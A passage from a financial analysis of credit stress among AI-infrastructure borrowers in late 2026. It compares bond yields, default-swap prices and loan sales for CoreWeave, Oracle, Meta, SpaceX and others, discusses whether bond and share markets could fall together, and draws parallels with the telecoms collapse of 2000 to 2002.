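A new loan would be a more useful test of the funding plan. Prior reported that banks would start marketing the $4.5 billion loan, secured on chips and the contract with Meta, in the week of 30 November at a yield of 7% to 7.5%. If lenders accept roughly that rate, CoreWeave can keep building without raising money from bondholders. If they ask for much more, the distress will have spread from the parent's unsecured bonds to the secured loans that the whole plan depends on.

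## Whether the stress reaches the larger AI borrowers

By early December, the stress that had pushed CoreWeave's bonds down to about three-quarters of face value had spread to Oracle, but not to the biggest cloud companies. Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave are easy to compare because all three have bonds due in 2031.

| Bond due in 2031 | Yield | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.85% | 3 November, when sold |
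| Oracle | 8.47% | 4 December |
| CoreWeave | about 18% | late November |

Meta's rate comes from Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). Oracle's comes from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of another Reuters report.

S&P Global still rated Oracle BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. But Oracle's bonds already yielded about as much as the average junk-rated bond, which had yielded 8.41% in mid-October. The warning about AI bonds was right about the neoclouds and increasingly right about Oracle, but wrong about Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which could still borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time, though at higher interest rates.

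### Who borrowed, and how much

AI-related debt issuance had reached $705 billion by 27 November, with hyperscalers accounting for roughly 40%, or about $280 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The totals for Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle in the next table come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) by Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco.

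| Borrower | Rating | Debt raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | none |
| Amazon | AA range | about $99 billion |
| Alphabet | AA range | about $80 billion |
| Meta | Aa3, in the AA range | about $50 billion |
| SpaceX | investment grade | about $65 billion |
| Oracle | BBB- | about $25 billion |
| CoreWeave | junk | $25.9 billion in nine months |

Brill's $25 billion figure for Meta leaves out two bond sales in November. With those included, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised about $254 billion. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies a similar total for hyperscalers in 2026, about $260 billion. The bank expected them to borrow a record $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report from September.

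Companies other than the hyperscalers, such as SpaceX, chip companies, neoclouds and data-centre developers, therefore borrowed more than $400 billion of the $705 billion. Some of them are financially strong, but together they account for more than half of the total.

Oracle's $25 billion understates how much lenders depend on it. Separate companies do much of the borrowing for data centres. They build a site, lease it to a technology company and use the rent to repay their lenders. The technology company commits to years of rent but does not report the construction loan as its own debt. One package of loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle will lease came to $38 billion, more than all the bonds Oracle sold in 2026.

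Bond investors have started to count the debt of these vehicles together with the bonds of the company behind them. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that, by this count, some institutions were close to their limits on lending to a single company.

### Separating government yields from spreads

Borrowing costs rose for everyone in 2026 because the yield on ten-year US government bonds climbed from about 4% to more than 5% by early October, as 许 noted. A company's higher borrowing costs therefore show that lenders had become more worried about it only if its spread over government bonds also widened.

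Meta's longest new bond, due in 2056, is a good example. Meta sold it on 3 November at a spread of 2.2 percentage points, nearly 0.9 points more than on the bonds it sold in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). Yields on the five bonds in the sale ran from 5.85% to 7.5%, according to DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026). That is a machine-written brief, but its lower figure matches the one in Reuters. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the longest bond, so

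7.5% = 5.3% government yield + 2.2% spread

At April's spread of about 1.3 points, Meta would have paid 6.6% on the same day. The wider spread costs it an extra $9 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed.

The effect on existing bondholders is much larger. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays 6.6% and costs $100 rises to 7.5%, its price falls to about $89. Bondholders lose 11% even though hardly anyone expects the company to default. A rise of 0.9 percentage points in government yields would cause the same loss, but it wouldn't mean that Meta's credit had weakened.

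A fall in the price of a long AI bond is weak evidence of distress until the reader knows how much of the fall came from a wider spread over government bonds. Most of the yield on Meta's new bond was the government yield.

### Oracle and SoftBank

Default swap prices exclude government yields, so they are a cleaner measure of how lenders see each company. The table gives five-year prices in basis points.

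| Company | Earlier in 2026 | October | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 45 (early July) | about 81 | – |
| SpaceX | about 110 (June) | 194 | – |
| Oracle | about 204 (early September) | 288 | 385 (4 December) |
| SoftBank | – | 424 | 501 (late November) |
| CoreWeave | – | above 1,000 | 1,314 (late November) |

The October prices for Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave come from KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, also a Reuters report. Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia hit records at the same time, but they were far cheaper than Oracle's. Few people had ever wanted to insure these companies' debt, so even a record price could be low.

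Unverified figures from The Culled Criterion put swap prices in late November at 356 basis points for Oracle and 501 for SoftBank. Oracle's figure is believable because its swap price rose 21 points to 385 on 4 December, so it must have been about 364 the day before. There is no similar check on SoftBank's figure, although it is in line with the 424 reported in October.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt nearly doubled in three months. Using the same calculation as for CoreWeave, with a 40% recovery, Oracle's implied chance of default within five years rose from about 16% to 27%. Both numbers are too high to use as forecasts, for the same reasons as CoreWeave's, but the increase is harder to dismiss. Oracle's bond yield is also consistent with the higher insurance price. Subtracting that price, 3.85%, from the 8.47% yield leaves about 4.6%, a reasonable yield for a government bond of the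 same length.

Oracle is more exposed than the larger cloud companies because it has a weaker rating and relies heavily on one customer. The rise on 4 December followed news that OpenAI, which has agreed to rent a huge amount of computing power from Oracle, would miss its revenue target. If S&P lowered Oracle's rating by one notch, its bonds would become junk, and many funds that hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell them or stop buying. The price probably already reflects some of that risk.

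SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, is a different case. S&P has long rated it below investment grade, and its lenders rely mainly on the value of what it owns, so a fall in AI shares weakens its credit directly. The rise from 424 to 501 happened while AI shares were falling, so it is not independent evidence that bond investors had found a new reason to worry.

### SpaceX's search for $40 billion

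SpaceX tested lenders' willingness to keep lending more than any other large borrower did. It raised $86 billion when it went public in June and then sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds. In early October, the Financial Times reported that it wanted to raise another $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips. In addition to running its rocket and satellite businesses, SpaceX rents these chips to AI companies.

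SpaceX's bonds fell on news of its $40 billion borrowing plan. On Wednesday 7 October the spread on its 2056 bond widened to 2.36 percentage points, up from 1.75 in June, and its credit default swaps reached a record 194 basis points, according to 张 in *SpaceX债券遭抛售、CDS飙至新高，400亿借贷计划引发市场担忧*. But only 0.09 points of the 0.61-point increase came that day, so investors had turned cautious well before they heard about the plan.

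SpaceX originally planned to borrow $10 billion from banks and sell $30 billion of investment-grade bonds. Shuli Ren, a Bloomberg columnist whom 张 cites, thought the timing was fairly good because the hyperscalers had sold no highly rated dollar bonds in September, which left investors with money to spend. But she warned that a deal of this size could lose its buyers overnight if the banks priced it too aggressively.

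Interest rates on SpaceX's $40 billion debt deal rose as it came together. On 22 October, lenders expected about 8.3% on the lowest-rated part and about 7.75% on debt secured on chips, according to DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*. Four days later, Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, put the highest rate at up to 8.75%, compared with a highest rate of 6.65% on the June bonds.

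Hoffman's headline goes too far in attributing the whole difference to fears about AI. If the 6.65% was for the 2056 bond, it implies a 30-year government yield of about 4.9% in June, and Meta's sale implies about 5.3% in early November. The rise in government yields would then account for roughly 0.4 points of the 2.1-point increase, and the wider spread on SpaceX's existing bond for another 0.6.

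The remaining 1.1 points reflect a mix of growing worry after 7 October and terms less attractive to lenders. The new debt came from private lenders, and its most expensive part had a lower rating than the rest. Most of the debt was also callable, meaning SpaceX can repay it early. Lenders charge extra for that because borrowers tend to repay early when they can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, and the lenders then stop earning the higher rate.

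Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, announced on 25 October that the deal had closed. Lenders supplied the full $40 billion within three weeks of the first reports, in the same month that CoreWeave's bonds collapsed. SpaceX could still borrow heavily, but at a rate that would have seemed far too high for the company in June.

### AI bonds and the wider bond market

Bonds from AI-related companies had a spread of about 115 basis points in September, compared with 78 for investment-grade bonds overall, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. Russell Brownback of the fund manager BlackRock said that some AA-rated companies were borrowing at spreads closer to those of BBB-rated companies.

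The fund managers who spoke to Reuters complained that there were too many bonds and that nobody knew when the next sale would come, but they were not worried about defaults at these companies. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said that Meta's and Alphabet's bonds had consistently offered more than those of companies with similar ratings, even though both companies generate a lot of cash. Buyers who expect cheaper bonds in a few months have good reason to hold out for a discount today. Buyers were right to expect more bonds, since Bloomberg Intelligence expected hyperscalers and neoclouds to invest almost $4.5 trillion over three years.

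Other companies had no such trouble. In September, the insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds to pay for an acquisition and received $65 billion of orders. Strong demand let it cut the spread on its 30-year bond by 35 basis points during the sale.

The November correction did little to change this. Investment-grade spreads widened by only 11 basis points as the S&P 500 fell, and they had been wider about 77% of the time since the financial crisis, according to EconoTimes. Depending on the index, the average spread was between the high 70s, Brill's figure for 30 November, and about 90 basis points.

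The earlier peaks in the next table are approximate levels of the ICE BofA indices, which are the usual benchmarks.

| Peak in spreads, basis points | Investment grade | Junk |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 260 | about 1,100 |
| 2008 | about 650 | about 2,200 |
| 2020 | about 400 | about 1,100 |
| 2022 | about 165 | about 600 |
| Autumn 2026 | 78 to 90 | roughly 300 in mid-October |

The 2026 figure for junk bonds is rough. It is the average junk yield of 8.41% on 14 October minus the ten-year government yield of 5.30%. Even if junk spreads had widened by another percentage point in November, they would still have been well below their 2022 peak, and 2022 was the mildest of these four episodes.

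The weakest companies looked much worse. Bonds rated CCC, close to the bottom of the scale, had a spread of more than 1,200 basis points by late November, and the gap between their spread and that of junk bonds in general was the widest on record. Investors were pulling away from companies that might not survive refinancing at high interest rates. Some of these were AI companies, but many simply had too much debt.

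But a steady index is only weak evidence that AI companies are not under stress, because they are a small part of it. Technology companies account for about 10.5% of the US corporate bond market, according to Bloomberg data that 张 cites. If the spread on every technology bond widened by 40 basis points and all other spreads stayed the same, the market's average spread would rise by only about 4 basis points.

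Ratings can also be slow to change, as they were when the telecoms boom collapsed. WorldCom, a telecoms company that had borrowed heavily to expand, still had an investment-grade rating in spring 2002 and went bankrupt that July. Oracle's bonds, like WorldCom's then, were trading as if they had a much lower rating, though nothing in Oracle's accounts has suggested fraud on the scale of WorldCom's.

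### Was the market closing?

In autumn 2026, neoclouds came close to being unable to sell new bonds at interest rates they could afford. Some shelved bond sales, and lenders demanded stricter terms even on projects whose debt a hyperscaler had guaranteed, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report of 9 November. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had ruled out selling unsecured bonds at current yields.

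Musk went further, writing that lenders had almost entirely cut off any company without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted that more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) quotes the posts. Musk had just secured a loan that his smaller competitors could not get, and he had an interest in making their prospects look hopeless. He was also exaggerating. In early October the neocloud Volta was raising a $5 billion loan at about 11%, although its lenders insisted on repayment in instalments rather than all at the end.

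For the hyperscalers, the signs of strain were milder:

- Alphabet had to offer buyers a large discount to complete its bond sale in August.
- Some of the hyperscalers' other deals drew fewer orders than investors were used to, or lost value soon after the sale.
- Since the middle of the year, short-term bonds had made up 46% of what hyperscalers sold, up from 30% in the first half.
- By late November, AI companies had to pay 18 to 20 basis points more on new bonds than on comparable ones already trading.

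Shorter bonds save money when long-term interest rates are much higher than short-term ones, which 张 gives as the reason for the shift. But the companies will have to refinance sooner. Microsoft and Alphabet can do that easily, while a weaker borrower that switched to shorter bonds would be taking a much bigger risk.

Meta's November bond sale is the best test of whether a hyperscaler could still borrow. Investors placed $58 billion of orders for $15 billion of bonds, or 3.9 times the amount on offer. In April they had placed $96 billion of orders for $25 billion, or 3.8 times. Meta had to offer a spread almost 0.9 percentage points wider than in April to attract about the same demand relative to the size of the sale.

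Order books also tend to overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for often ask for more than they want. The spread is a better guide because buyers are accepting that return for as long as they own the bond. Meta narrowed the spread on its longest bond by 0.3 points during the sale, and buyers stayed.

The next day Meta sold its first bonds in euros, raising €9 billion. The sale drew €53 billion of orders, the most for any corporate bond sale in Europe, according to 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026). Meta had planned to raise about $20 billion across both currencies but raised about $25 billion. It again paid a premium to borrow, and *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) compares its cost with that of its closest rival.

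Both sales took place before the worst of the stock market's fall. A large, well-received bond sale by a hyperscaler in December or January would be stronger evidence.

### Loans the banks wanted to sell

Banks that arrange a large construction loan usually keep part of it and sell the rest to other lenders. According to SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), by mid-October a group including JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese banks SMBC and MUFG had been unable for more than six months to sell the $38 billion of loans for Oracle's future sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The page is a set of machine-written summaries, and its details may be unreliable, since one summary gives Oracle's swap price as 151 basis points while Reuters reported 288.

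Other reports describe the same problem on a smaller scale. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, reported that an unnamed seller offered about a dozen data-centre loans worth $500 million in early November. One loan was for a site in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, where Oracle had given notice of force majeure, a claim that events beyond its control excused it from its obligations. Lenders to an unfinished data centre have particular reason to fear such a notice because they usually depend on rent that starts only when the building is ready.

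Later that month the Dutch bank ING and France's Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million of data-centre debt, some of it also for Oracle projects, according to 星島日報, a Chinese-language newspaper. The two reports may describe some of the same loans, so adding the amounts together could count some debt twice.

Most banks limit how much they lend to one company or industry, so a bank at its limit has to sell old loans, even good ones, before it can make new ones. But these banks had other worries too. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that public opposition threatened to stop large projects.

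The sale price would help tell these motives apart. A bank that sells at 99 cents on the dollar probably just wants the space, while one that accepts 80 cents expects losses. SnipVote mentions discounts on some loans, and the case for real distress would be even weaker without them.

JPMorgan and Citigroup were also looking for investors to share the risk on portfolios of AI loans, according to *AI debt is getting passed around, Nvidia's shipments are getting blocked* (Mark, 2026). In some of these deals, known as synthetic risk transfers, the bank keeps the loans and pays investors to cover part of any losses. This reduces the bank's losses if a data centre fails, but not the total loss.

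The loans known to be for sale are small compared with the banks' total lending. The Federal Reserve's November report put the largest US banks' exposure to AI at nearly $1 trillion, according to *This is getting ugly* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that compares the situation to 2008. The $38 billion package is less than 4% of that, and banks outside the US hold part of it. The bigger danger for borrowers is that banks with unsold loans will turn down the next project.

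### Can the hyperscalers pay?

Hyperscalers' debt rose by $365 billion between the end of 2024 and late 2026, while their annual EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment) rose by $323 billion, according to Brill. That is $1.13 of added debt for every extra dollar of yearly earnings, which most lenders would not consider excessive. CoreWeave's interest bill, by contrast, was four times its operating income.

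EBITDA makes companies that buy a lot of chips look more profitable than they are, because it excludes the cost of replacing those chips. Free cash flow, the money left after investment, is a stricter measure. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to become positive again by 2029. Until then they will need lenders, shareholders or their own savings to cover the gap.

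The larger AI borrowers can afford the interest. If they borrowed the $420 billion that Goldman expects in 2027, all at the 7.5% that Meta paid on its longest bond, the interest would be $31.5 billion a year, about a tenth of the growth in their EBITDA since 2024. Paying for the data centres is harder, and depends on EBITDA continuing to grow by 30% a year until 2029, as forecast.

Brill's employer may own some of the bonds in question, so his reassurance deserves some scepticism. Despite his reassuring numbers, he is holding money back because he expects AI bonds to get cheaper.

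Meta also has choices that weaker borrowers lack. It owed $83.7 billion at the end of September, before the November sales added about $25 billion. Moody's still expected it to hold more cash than debt, and Meta had expanded plans for a share sale that could raise up to $97.5 billion. It planned to invest between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, but the terms of its bonds don't require it to invest that much again.

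If borrowing became too expensive, Meta or Amazon could build fewer data centres, which their bondholders would probably welcome. But the neoclouds, chipmakers and developers that depend on the companies' spending would lose business.

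## How a fall in one market could cause a fall in the other

If AI companies cut back on data centres because borrowing had become too expensive, chipmakers would sell fewer chips and their shares would fall. If AI shares fell first, the companies would raise less money from shareholders, and lenders would have less equity to protect them against losses. NOWnews's claim that both markets could fall together requires either one of these chains of events or a common cause.

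Doubt about AI companies' future revenue was a common cause of the falls in both markets in the autumn of 2026, and it explains more of them than either chain of effects from one market to the other. Parts of both chains were already affecting the neoclouds, but they had barely begun to affect the hyperscalers.

### From bonds to shares

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | Evidence, October to early December 2026 | What would stop it | Time |
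|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders charge more | Strong: Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave all paid or faced higher rates | Lower government yields, fewer new bonds | Days to weeks |
| Companies build less | Some neoclouds shelved bond sales, but Meta still planned to invest at least $135 billion in 2026 | Profits from older businesses, secured loans, customers' advances | 3 to 12 months |
| Chipmakers lose orders | No clear evidence | Richer companies buying the chips instead | 6 to 12 months |
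| Chip shares fall | They fell, but without a known drop in orders | Prices that already allow for weaker sales | Hours, once investors expect fewer orders |
| Brokers make margin calls | Weak evidence of widespread calls | Spare cash, small loans | Hours to three weeks |

The second step is the weakest. CoreWeave planned to spend about $38 billion in 2026, equal to about 5% of the $725 billion that seven of the largest US technology companies were expected to invest that year (Moyo 2026, *How Vulnerable Are US Financial Markets?*). And if CoreWeave couldn't afford its chips, a customer such as Meta might well buy them and run them itself.

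Chipmakers would lose a lot of orders only if the hyperscalers cut back too. According to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of ten large technology companies found that data-centre builders were relying more on debt because their AI investment nearly matched the cash from their operations. Chipmakers paid for their own expansion, so expensive debt threatens them mainly through their customers.

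Brill forecasts that hyperscalers will spend about $200 billion more than they take in during 2027. That is roughly the most they would have to cut from investment, even if they could not borrow, sell shares or use savings. It is about 13% of the $1.5 trillion a year that Bloomberg Intelligence expected hyperscalers and neoclouds to invest on average.

A 13% cut could still hurt chip shares badly. Suppose investors expect a chipmaker's sales to rise from $100 to $130. If its customers buy 13% less than planned, sales reach only $113, and growth is 13% instead of 30%. A share price based on 30% growth would then be too high.

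Guarantees create a faster link that doesn't depend on new orders. Chipmakers often guarantee that the chips behind a loan will keep a certain value, according to *美联储重磅报告* (2026), the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's summary of the Federal Reserve's November Financial Stability Report. If a chipmaker guarantees that a chip will sell for $40 in four years and it sells for $25, the chipmaker owes the lender $15, probably at a time when its new chips are also selling badly.

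Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that seven big technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and made over $2 trillion of other commitments. These other commitments include value guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, where the customer pays even for what it doesn't use.

The $3 trillion total is a maximum, not an amount of debt. It includes guarantees, which cost nothing if the chips hold their price. It also counts future payments at face value, but even payments that are certain to be made are worth less today than their sum. For example, a lease that costs $1 trillion in equal instalments over 15 years has a present value of about $650 billion at an interest rate of 6%.

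### From shares to bonds

| Step | Evidence, October to early December 2026 | What would stop it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies raise less by selling shares | True of CoreWeave, but Anthropic completed a record sale | Investors who still want AI shares | Days to months |
| Convertible bonds become too expensive to sell | Nebius's existing ones fell to 70 cents on the dollar | A recovery in the share price | Days |
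| Refinancing gets harder | CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt at current yields | Long-dated debt, secured loans | Until the next large repayment |
| Spreads widen | Sharply for CoreWeave and Oracle, little for the wider market | Low debts, steady profits | Hours to weeks |

Investors were buying new shares in November, when Anthropic completed its record sale, but weaker companies found it harder to raise money this way. The fall in CoreWeave's share price, for example, had halved the amount it could raise.

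Convertible bonds are more fragile because they depend on both markets. If a company's ordinary bonds yield 9.6%, the interest and final repayment on its six-year convertible paying 1.75% are worth about $65 per $100 of face value. Buyers will pay full price only if they think the right to swap the bond for shares is worth the remaining $35.

If the yield on the company's ordinary bonds rises to 16%, those payments are worth only $46. The right to shares would then have to be worth $54, but a fall in the share price has reduced its value. The company would have to offer a much higher interest rate or many more shares. It can therefore become unable to sell convertible bonds just when it can't afford to issue ordinary ones either.

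A company's share price also indicates how well its lenders are protected. Suppose a company's business is worth $100 and it owes $60, so its shares are worth $40. If the business loses a fifth of its value, the shares fall by half, to $20. The debt is still fully covered, but the lenders' cushion has shrunk from 40% of the business's value to 25%, so they will reasonably want a wider spread.

Investors can spread losses from one market to another even when the companies in those markets have nothing in common. The Bank of England warned that in a severe shock, investors who lose money on shares might sell government bonds to reduce their borrowing, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report. Those sales would raise government bond yields, which investors use to price AI bonds.

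Hedge funds had just done something similar in France. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited market intelligence that their selling had helped to push up French government bond yields. But the effect on other countries' bonds was small.

The autumn's share losses had little effect on investment-grade spreads either, but the riskiest AI borrowers depend on a narrower group of lenders. Lichtenberg reported that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders held the riskier parts of data-centre debt. These lenders include business development companies, which are funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses. According to 第一财经's summary of the Fed's report, their prices had recently dropped, some were limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more money than they were putting in. A fund in that position can't easily refinance a neocloud, even if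 it still considers the company a good investment.

### Interest rates as a common cause

The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, part of its May 2026 report, describes how higher interest rates can hurt shares and bonds together by lowering asset prices and raising companies' interest bills. Companies with heavy debts suffer most when they have to refinance. In July, Moyo named higher rates and a loss of confidence in a few big technology companies as the two likely triggers for a sharp correction.

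A ten-year government bond that pays 4% loses about a tenth of its price when its yield rises from 4% to 5.365%, the level the ten-year Treasury yield reportedly reached on 7 October.

For shares, a simple formula shows both the danger and the escape:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate of payouts)

With a payout of $3, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, a share is worth $100. If the required return rises to 9%, the price falls to $75. If expected growth also rises to 6%, the price stays at $100.

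Investors expected AI to raise profits a lot, which probably explains why rising government bond yields didn't bring stocks down for most of 2026. Yields climbed by more than a percentage point, yet the S&P 500 set a record on 6 October, a day before the reported peak in yields.

The best evidence that interest rates were a common cause comes from 14 October, when government bonds, shares and CoreWeave's 2032 bond all fell after the report of accelerating inflation.

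The explanation fits less well after that. The ten-year yield had reportedly dropped to 4.93% by 30 October, but CoreWeave's 2032 bond yielded more than 16% a week later. If government yields were still near their late-October level, the bond's spread had widened by about 1.4 percentage points in three weeks. The AI share losses of 22 October don't fit well either, since most other shares rose that day.

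Interest rates may have mattered again on 19 November, when almost every share fell. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported that day that some Fed policymakers had raised the idea of a half-point increase in December. The timing is only suggestive. Over November as a whole, government bonds cushioned investors' losses on shares, which they would not have done if rising yields had been the main problem.

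The Bank of England wrote that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world by increasing the demand for capital. If so, AI companies' borrowing is making their own borrowing more expensive. The Bank did not estimate the size of this effect, and it also blamed the conflict in the Middle East, which had raised energy prices and inflation.

Higher yields reduce prices within minutes, but they raise a company's interest bill only as it replaces old fixed-rate debt. A fall in inflation, or a central bank willing to cut rates, would break the link.

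### Who will pay for AI

Both shareholders and lenders need AI companies' customers to spend much more. In early October, Torsten Sløk of the investment firm Apollo pointed out that analysts expected technology companies' operating cash flow to double to about $2.4 trillion by 2028 but expected fairly weak cash flow at other companies, according to 华尔街见闻. Those other companies would have to buy the AI services, so the forecasts are either too low for them or too high for the technology companies.

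On 9 November Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said AI investment posed risks to financial stability if markets overvalued the returns or profits arrived late (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). Late profits can be enough to ruin a borrower, because a company with $11 billion of debt due in 2027 can't wait an extra two years for them the way shareholders can.

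The clearest example of this common cause came on 4 December. After news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, Oracle's debt became more expensive to insure and Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Nvidia also had bad news about its accounts that day, but OpenAI's shortfall better explains the rise in the cost of insuring Oracle's debt, because Oracle relies heavily on rent from OpenAI.

Long contracts slow the spread of a fall from one market to the other. A disappointing quarter for AI demand would hardly change CoreWeave's revenue at first. But a contract protects a lender only as long as the customer can pay. If OpenAI failed to pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe rent to the owner of the data centre, and the owner would still owe the bank. Investors can price in these missed payments in an afternoon, even though the payments would fall due over years.

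### Which market moved first

| 2026 | Shares | AI credit |
|---|---|---|
| Early September to 6 October | S&P 500 climbs to a record | Insurance on Oracle's debt gets more expensive |
| 14 October | S&P 500 falls 1.1% | CoreWeave's 2032 bond yields above 15% |
| 5–6 November | Leveraged funds sell an estimated $57 billion | The same bond yields above 16% |
| 20 November | Nvidia falls 14%, S&P 500 falls 3.7% | Investment-grade spreads widen only slightly over the whole correction |
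| 23–25 November | AI shares rally | Insurance on CoreWeave's debt reaches a record price |
| 4 December | Nvidia falls 7.81% | Insurance on Oracle's debt rises to 385 basis points |

In the autumn, the credit market weakened before the stock market. Lenders were already charging more for AI risk in the week the S&P 500 set its record, six weeks before the worst share losses. But chip shares had also dropped sharply in July, well before the autumn rise in Oracle's swap price, so which market fell first depends on the starting date. In late November, shares recovered while the price of CoreWeave's swaps rose.

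A proper test would use daily prices over many months:

share return today = a + b × yesterday's change in spread + error

If b is reliably negative, wider spreads tend to come before share losses. The scattered prices in press reports are too few to estimate b. Default swaps on some AI companies also trade so rarely that a quoted price may be out of date, which would make the credit market appear to react later than it does.

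In an earlier study of daily prices from 2000 to 2002, Lars Norden and Martin Weber found that share returns usually moved before default swaps and bonds.

In its outlook for 2027, Bank of America reportedly expects the reverse, with bonds showing trouble first and shares losing more. The autumn of 2026 gives some support to the first part. The second part is almost automatic, because companies must pay bondholders before shareholders, so bondholders can still be repaid in full after the shares collapse. CoreWeave's shares lost 49% after the end of September, while someone who bought its 2032 bond when it was issued in June had lost about 23% by November, before interest.

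### The telecoms collapse of 2000 to 2002

The closest precedent for two bubbles bursting together is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Companies borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic they expected to grow almost without limit. The Fed's November report compares that boom with the current one in data centres, and 第一财经 reported the Fed's view that data-centre investment may soon outpace investment in the telecoms cycle.

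Estimates of the telecoms companies' borrowing vary with the countries and loans they include, but usually exceed $1 trillion worldwide, or roughly $2 trillion at 2026 prices. The Fed puts outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, excluding private loans.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | The Nasdaq composite peaks at 5,049 |
| November 2000 | ICG Communications, a US phone and data company, files for bankruptcy |
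| April 2001 | Winstar, a wireless company, files for bankruptcy after its supplier Lucent refuses it more credit |
| January 2002 | Global Crossing files for bankruptcy with about $12 billion of debt |
| July 2002 | WorldCom files for bankruptcy with about $41 billion of debt |
| 9 October 2002 | The Nasdaq composite closes 78% below its peak |

Shares fell first, and then the companies ran out of money. While share prices were high, a company that spent more than it earned could sell more shares. Once prices began to fall in March 2000, it had to rely on its cash and its lenders' patience. ICG filed for bankruptcy about eight months later. WorldCom, where accounting fraud had hidden the problem, lasted more than two years.

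Credit spreads widened long before the shares peaked, which made them a very early warning. The average spread on US junk bonds rose from less than 300 basis points in early 1998 to about 500 by March 2000. An investor who sold shares when spreads first widened would have missed most of the boom.

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, counted about $64 billion of defaults on US junk bonds in 2001 and $97 billion in 2002, the latter almost 13% of the market. Telecoms companies accounted for much of the total. Bonds traded at about 25 cents on the dollar just after default. Holders of WorldCom's main bonds eventually received new bonds and shares worth about 36 cents on the dollar.

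A buyer of CoreWeave's bonds at $77 roughly breaks even if the company defaults after four years and creditors recover 40%. If creditors recover only 25%, the buyer gets $63.50 in total and loses money.

The suppliers' shares also collapsed. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion of financing, and its shares lost more than 98%. But Cisco, which had hardly any debt and was profitable in most years, lost almost 90% of its market value. Cisco's case is more worrying for Nvidia's shareholders, because it shows that a financially sound supplier's shares can crash simply because its customers stop buying.

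Today's borrowers differ from the telecoms companies in several ways, not all of them reassuring.

- **Cash.** Most of the telecoms borrowers that failed had no large profits from another business. Hyperscalers do, and the Fed noted that this had reduced their need for debt, at least until 2026. CoreWeave is much more like the companies of 2000.
- **Demand.** Most of the new fibre lay unused for years after the crash. In 2026 computing power was scarce enough for CoreWeave to raise its prices, and even its older chips were renting for more.
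- **The assets.** Fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips may be out of date within a few years. A glut of chips would clear sooner than the glut of fibre did, but lenders would also recover less if they had to wait.
- **Interest rates.** The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. In late 2026 its policymakers were discussing how fast to raise rates.

Falling government yields helped the stronger borrowers refinance after 2000. The Fed may not be able to provide the same relief this time if inflation stays high.

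### The central banks' assessments

The Bank of England published its half-yearly report on 26 November, four days before the NOWnews article, and it may be among the unnamed foreign sources. Its warning is more cautious than "two bubbles could burst". The Bank wrote that AI financing was growing very quickly and was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Together with higher interest rates and growing government debt, this raised the risk of several things going wrong at once.

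But the Bank also reported that spillovers from one market to another had been limited so far. It said that swings in investors' expectations about AI earnings had made markets volatile, and that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some of the moves. The report came out after the 8.6% fall in the S&P 500, so the limited spillovers are fairly good evidence that the links between markets were still weak under real pressure.

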